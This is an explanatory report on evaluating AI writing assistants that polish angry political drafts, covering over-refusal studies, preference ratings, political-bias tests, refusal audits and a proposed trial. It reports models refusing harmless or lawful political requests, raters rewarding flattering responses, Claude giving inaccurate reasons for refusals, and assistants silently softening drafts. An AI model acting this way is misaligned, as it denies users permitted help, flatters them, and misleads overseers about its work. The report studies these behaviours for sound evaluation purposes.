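Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, found that models that refused harmless requests had focused on sensitive words and neglected the context. Their example is a request for a "dangerous" cake that will "explode" with flavour. They also asked GPT-4o what had triggered refusals in 500 prompts from earlier tests, and used the answers to write new prompts. One of their three methods was to add extreme emotion, such as anger, disgust or despair. This suggests that anger alone can make a model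 more likely to refuse, although they combined the methods when searching for the most effective prompts.

Training can make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. In Chen and Chen's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declined to polish some of the most hostile comments. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 3,000 harmless prompts with suitable responses. It then over-refused up to 30% less often than versions trained on the next-best data, and it still refused harmful requests. Their prompts weren't political drafts, so a developer would need to repeat the exercise with angry letters and posts.

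Developers can also test each written principle separately. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a set of difficult prompts for this purpose, produced through AI generation and expert review. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. A similar panel could judge whether a note about Holt's money is helpful, especially if the panel included both her supporters and opponents.

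### Why instant ratings can mislead

In the other common method, users or paid raters compare responses or give them a thumbs up or down. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict those reactions, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

Timing is a problem for writing assistants because the resident rates the edit on seeing it, before any neighbour has read the post or Holt has replied. At that moment, a fluent paragraph that calls the resident's anger entirely justified may look better than a plain edit with an awkward question underneath. Experiments have found that people rate flattering answers more highly, and that writers like AI paragraphs less when researchers select versions that distort the writers' views less.

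Sharma and colleagues found the same tension in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got thumbs up more often than average. But the rate was well below average when users appeared to have already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. The rate was low partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as evidence of such cases. Still, the contrast suggests that approval can change once people see the consequences.

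The researchers then tested whether a preference model would correct the problem. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement, and generated 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of bad responses. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, so those general aims weren't enough to discourage the behaviour, and a developer would have to reward restraint more directly.

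Ratings collected after sending would reflect things that nobody knows during editing. A week later, an assistant could ask, "Would you send the same message again?" By then the resident might know whether the claim about Brightwater Homes was true, how the neighbours reacted and whether the post still sounded like the resident's own words. The assistant should also follow up with people who decided not to send a message, because some will wish they had spoken up.

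Late ratings have faults too. Many people won't answer, and those who do may judge the message by how things turned out. If Holt loses her seat, a reckless post may look wise. Sharma and colleagues found that people who have adopted false beliefs may also stay satisfied. The writer's later opinion can help measure regret, but a developer needs other evidence of harm to Holt.

### How sure should the assistant be before it comments?

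Any detector will sometimes flag a draft that needs no comment. Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on how often comments help, how much they help, and how much the unneeded ones annoy people.

Let p be the chance that a comment helps, B its benefit when it does, and C its cost when it doesn't. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Commenting is worthwhile when the first exceeds the second:

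pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

The threshold is 1/11 (about 9%) if the benefit is ten times the harm, and 1/3 (about 33%) if it is twice the harm.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant receives one million requests to polish political drafts, and 2% of the drafts merit a comment, mostly because they contain an unsupported accusation. A detector catches 80% of those drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

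| | Assistant comments | Assistant stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft merits a comment | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Draft doesn't merit one | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |

Only 16,000 of the detector's 65,000 comments, or about 25%, go to drafts that merit them, even though the detector looks accurate. Most drafts are fine, so even a small error rate among them produces many needless comments. If every merited comment helps, p is about 25%. That value passes the test when B is ten times C and fails when B is only twice C.

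Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching every draft that merits a comment. If the detector caught all 20,000 such drafts but still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, p would rise only to 29%, which fails the stricter test. If it caught 80% as before but halved its false alarms, p would be about 40%, which passes.

The setting matters just as much. In a general chatbot, perhaps only 0.2% of requests to polish political text merit a comment. About 3% of the same detector's flags would be correct, too few to pass either test. In a tool for writing formal complaints about officials, the share of requests that merit a comment might be 10%, and 64% of the flags would be correct. A company that moves a detector from one product to another should retest it.

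These figures are optimistic because they assume writers act on every deserved comment. If only a third do, p falls from 25% to about 8%, which is too low to justify commenting even when the benefit is ten times the harm. A vague comment about hostility could easily fail for this reason.

Some kinds of friction do more harm than others. A one-line comment under a finished edit takes a few seconds to read, but an overnight delay can make the writer miss the chance to influence a vote. A detector may be accurate enough to justify the comment but far too inaccurate to justify the delay. If needless comments lead writers to ignore later ones, as seems to have happened with many Twitter users, C should include that effect as well as the annoyance of a single comment.

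B and C may also apply to different people. If the note stops a false accusation, much of the benefit goes to Holt, while the resident has to deal with every false alarm. Adding the two together is defensible for a serious accusation, but it shouldn't become a way to justify burdening writers to improve public manners. A developer should at least calculate the benefit to the writer and the benefit to others separately.

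### A test set for angry drafts

In real posts, anger, insults and accusations tend to appear together. If an assistant comments on an angry post alleging bribery, a tester can't tell whether it reacted to the anger or the accusation. Testers can solve this by writing many versions of the same draft, changing one feature at a time.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used this approach to study refusals. They wrote requests for help with 18 topics, varying whether the task was to organise people or only to express an opinion, whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. This gave 216 political requests, which differed between the three places only in the city names and the word for the government. They added 12 non-political requests for comparison.

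A test for writing assistants could vary six features:

| Feature | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Calm or furious | "I oppose the closure" or "I'm furious and you should be too" |
| Factual accusation | None, unsupported or supported | The claim about the money is absent, stands alone or comes with an email that proves it |
| Threat | Absent or present | "We'll be waiting outside her house" |
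| Target | A councillor, a private neighbour or the whole council | Councillor Holt or the man next door |
| Target's party | Labour or Conservative | The same complaint about either party |
| Dialect | Standard English or another dialect | "Nobody asked us" or "Ain't nobody asked us" |

Those choices give 144 versions of each draft, or 2,880 drafts across 20 local issues. A tester should run each one several times, because a model can respond differently to the same request. People who speak the dialects should write the dialect versions, since models tend to replace dialect with standard English. Including some non-political drafts, such as a furious complaint about a plumber, would show whether the assistant is more cautious about politics than about other disputes.

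The assistant then needs five separate scores, because each is easy to achieve by behaving badly in some other way.

| Score | How to measure it | A bad assistant that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Did it return a usable edit? | One that also polishes threats |
| Tone and position kept | People rate the anger and opinion in both texts without knowing which is the edit | One that returns every draft unchanged |
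| Unsupported accusations caught | How many get a specific note or question? | One that comments on everything |
| Needless comments | How many harmless or well-supported drafts get a comment anyway? | One that never comments |
| Changes disclosed | Do the changes it lists match the ones it made? | One that rewrites everything and admits it |

When a draft contains a threat, the tester should count the task as complete if the assistant helps with the other sentences. The tester should also compare all five scores across parties and dialects. An assistant that catches 80% of unsupported accusations overall might catch 95% of those against one party and 65% of those against the other.

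An AI model can do some of the grading. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its political test, and the model agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgements about whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but never did the task.

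The same mistake would be serious here, because a silently softened draft also sounds helpful. People should therefore grade the tone of at least a sample of drafts. The graders should include people who support the target and people who don't, because what counts as an insult depends partly on the reader.

Developers would also need to keep some issues out of the training data and test the assistant on them. Otherwise they might not notice that it has learned to question an accusation that housebuilders paid councillors, but misses the same accusation about a bus company and a school governor.

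### Tests of political bias

The best-known company tests measure whether a model treats the left and the right alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One question on the US border mentions "racist border militarization", while another begins by describing an invasion.

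GPT-5 then graded the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. For its older models, OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. It found that bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier models.

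Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. This matters for angry drafts because it shows that a user's emotion can change how a model handles the content. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about unrelated topics such as recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias on political requests.

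OpenAI's standard allows a model to mirror the user's tone but not to amplify their political stance, so an edit could keep "I'm furious" but not add "and the whole council is rotten." But the standard needs some adjusting for editing, because covering both sides is good when someone asks about border policy and would be a mistake in a post urging people to vote Holt out.

Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained requests for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

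| Model | Even-handed pairs | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison isn't quite fair. It ran Grok, Llama and its own models with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and system prompts can noticeably change the result. The comparison also focused on American politics and single short requests.

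Newer Claude models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. With scores this high, the test can reveal a sudden decline but can hardly distinguish one good model from another.

Pairing prompts is a good way to check whether an assistant treats Labour and Conservative drafts the same, but it doesn't show whether that treatment is good. An assistant that turned every furious post into a note of mild concern, whichever party it attacked, could get a perfect score for even-handedness. The second measure, which gives credit for acknowledging the other side, is even less suitable for editing, because an assistant would get that credit for inserting "although Councillor Holt has many supporters" into the draft.

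### Audits of refusals

Other groups test whether models will write contested political text. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 prompts each about lawful but disputed subjects, such as reparations for slavery, the origin of Covid-19 and transgender athletes. It requested the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. The table shows how many prompts the models accepted.

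| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | Facebook posts in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 33% (earlier Google model) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 56% (earlier OpenAI model) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 0% (earlier Anthropic model) |
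| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | Not tested |

Most models would more readily explain an opinion than help someone post it. This matters for the resident, who wants a post. But the resident has already written a draft, and a model may be more willing to edit a user's words than to write its own. The think tank ran each prompt only once and added prompts after 2024, so the comparison over time is rough.

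SpeechMap uses a similar method on a larger range of models. All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test* explains that a judge model sorts answers into complete, evasive and refused. Mistral's Large 3 scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98%, while OpenAI and Anthropic ranked 16th and 18th of 19 companies on an index of recent releases. SpeechMap's developer says a score of 100% was never the goal. It shouldn't be the goal for a writing assistant either, because the assistant should be willing to help with "Vote her out in May" but not with the line about Holt's house.

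The Oversight Board's newer audit, run in March 2026, shows how much the target of a request can affect whether models refuse it. The Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places where people can freely criticise the authorities, including the UK and Japan. They refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, even though the requests came from Australia. The figures for individual models call for caution. According to the report's text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests, but one of the report's tables lists a 25% refusal rate for its requests about Taiwan.

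The explanations were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and once said its rule covered any political figure "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. An assistant might be just as unreliable about why it softened a sentence or suggested waiting, so a test of disclosure should compare the two texts rather than rely on the assistant's account of its reasons.

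A September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues more carefully separates the target of a request from its type. All the requests concerned lawful, nonviolent activity. Models from Chinese companies refused 86% of requests about China but only 24% of otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy. American models refused 23% and 0%, respectively. Both groups refused requests to organise people more often than requests only to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

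For a resident writing about a British or American council, then, outright refusal by a leading American model is probably rare, so tests should concentrate on subtler changes. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. These answers sent the user to official channels, for example, or gave heavily qualified help. A count of refusals would miss both these deflections and silent softening.

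When Liu and colleagues asked three of the Chinese models whether requests to criticise the government involved organising anyone, the models correctly said no 95% of the time. Yet the Chinese models as a group had refused 42% of such requests that opposed the government when these were in English. A model trained to recognise a distinction may therefore fail to act on it. Developers should test separately whether an assistant can identify an unsupported sentence when asked and whether it mentions the problem while polishing a draft.

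All these tests assess only the model's answer, not what happens when people receive the message. As their developers describe them, none starts with a user's own angry draft, checks whether the edit keeps the draft's tone and position, or counts needless comments.

### A trial that follows the message

To measure regret and harm, researchers would need to run a randomised trial in a real product, preferably an email program, where they can see whether a message was sent. Users would agree in advance to take part. The software would randomly assign each user to a group when the detector first flagged one of their drafts, and keep them in that group, as Twitter did in its trial.

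One group of users would get only the polished text. Another would also get a question about any unsupported accusation, a third would get a comment on hostile tone, and a fourth would get an offer to hold the message until the next day. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a specific question works better than a comment on tone. The researchers should exclude messages that contain threats, because it would be wrong to ignore some threats for the sake of an experiment.

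After a day, a week and three months, the software would ask writers whether they regretted sending the message or not sending it, and whether it still expressed what they meant. The later dates matter because a reply from Holt, or a correction, may take time to arrive.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose, as a guess, that 10% of writers regret a flagged message and the question about sources cuts this to 8%. The researchers would need about 3,200 answers from each of the two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If half the writers replied, and the detector flagged 6.5% of drafts as in the invented case above, those two groups alone would need drafts from roughly 200,000 people. A large email company could manage that, but a university probably couldn't do it alone.

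Measuring harm to recipients requires different evidence. Fact-checkers could examine a sample of the accusations that writers sent, without knowing which group they came from, and count the false ones. Councillors' offices that agreed to take part could rate how threatening or useful they found each letter. A panel of local residents could read the public posts and report what they then believed about the person named. Together, these measures would show whether asking about the money prevents false claims or mostly persuades people to delete true ones they can't yet prove.

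The results would apply best to people willing to let researchers read their political messages, and those people may be more open to advice than most. In the Reddit chatbot experiment, only about 12% of those invited took part. A company could partly check for this difference, without reading anyone's messages, by comparing how often participants and other users dismissed the same notes.

The trial would also replace the guesses in the decision rule with estimates from data. The share of comments that led to a correction the writer still approved of a week later would give a rough value for p. The number of people who switched the feature off after a needless comment would help to estimate C.
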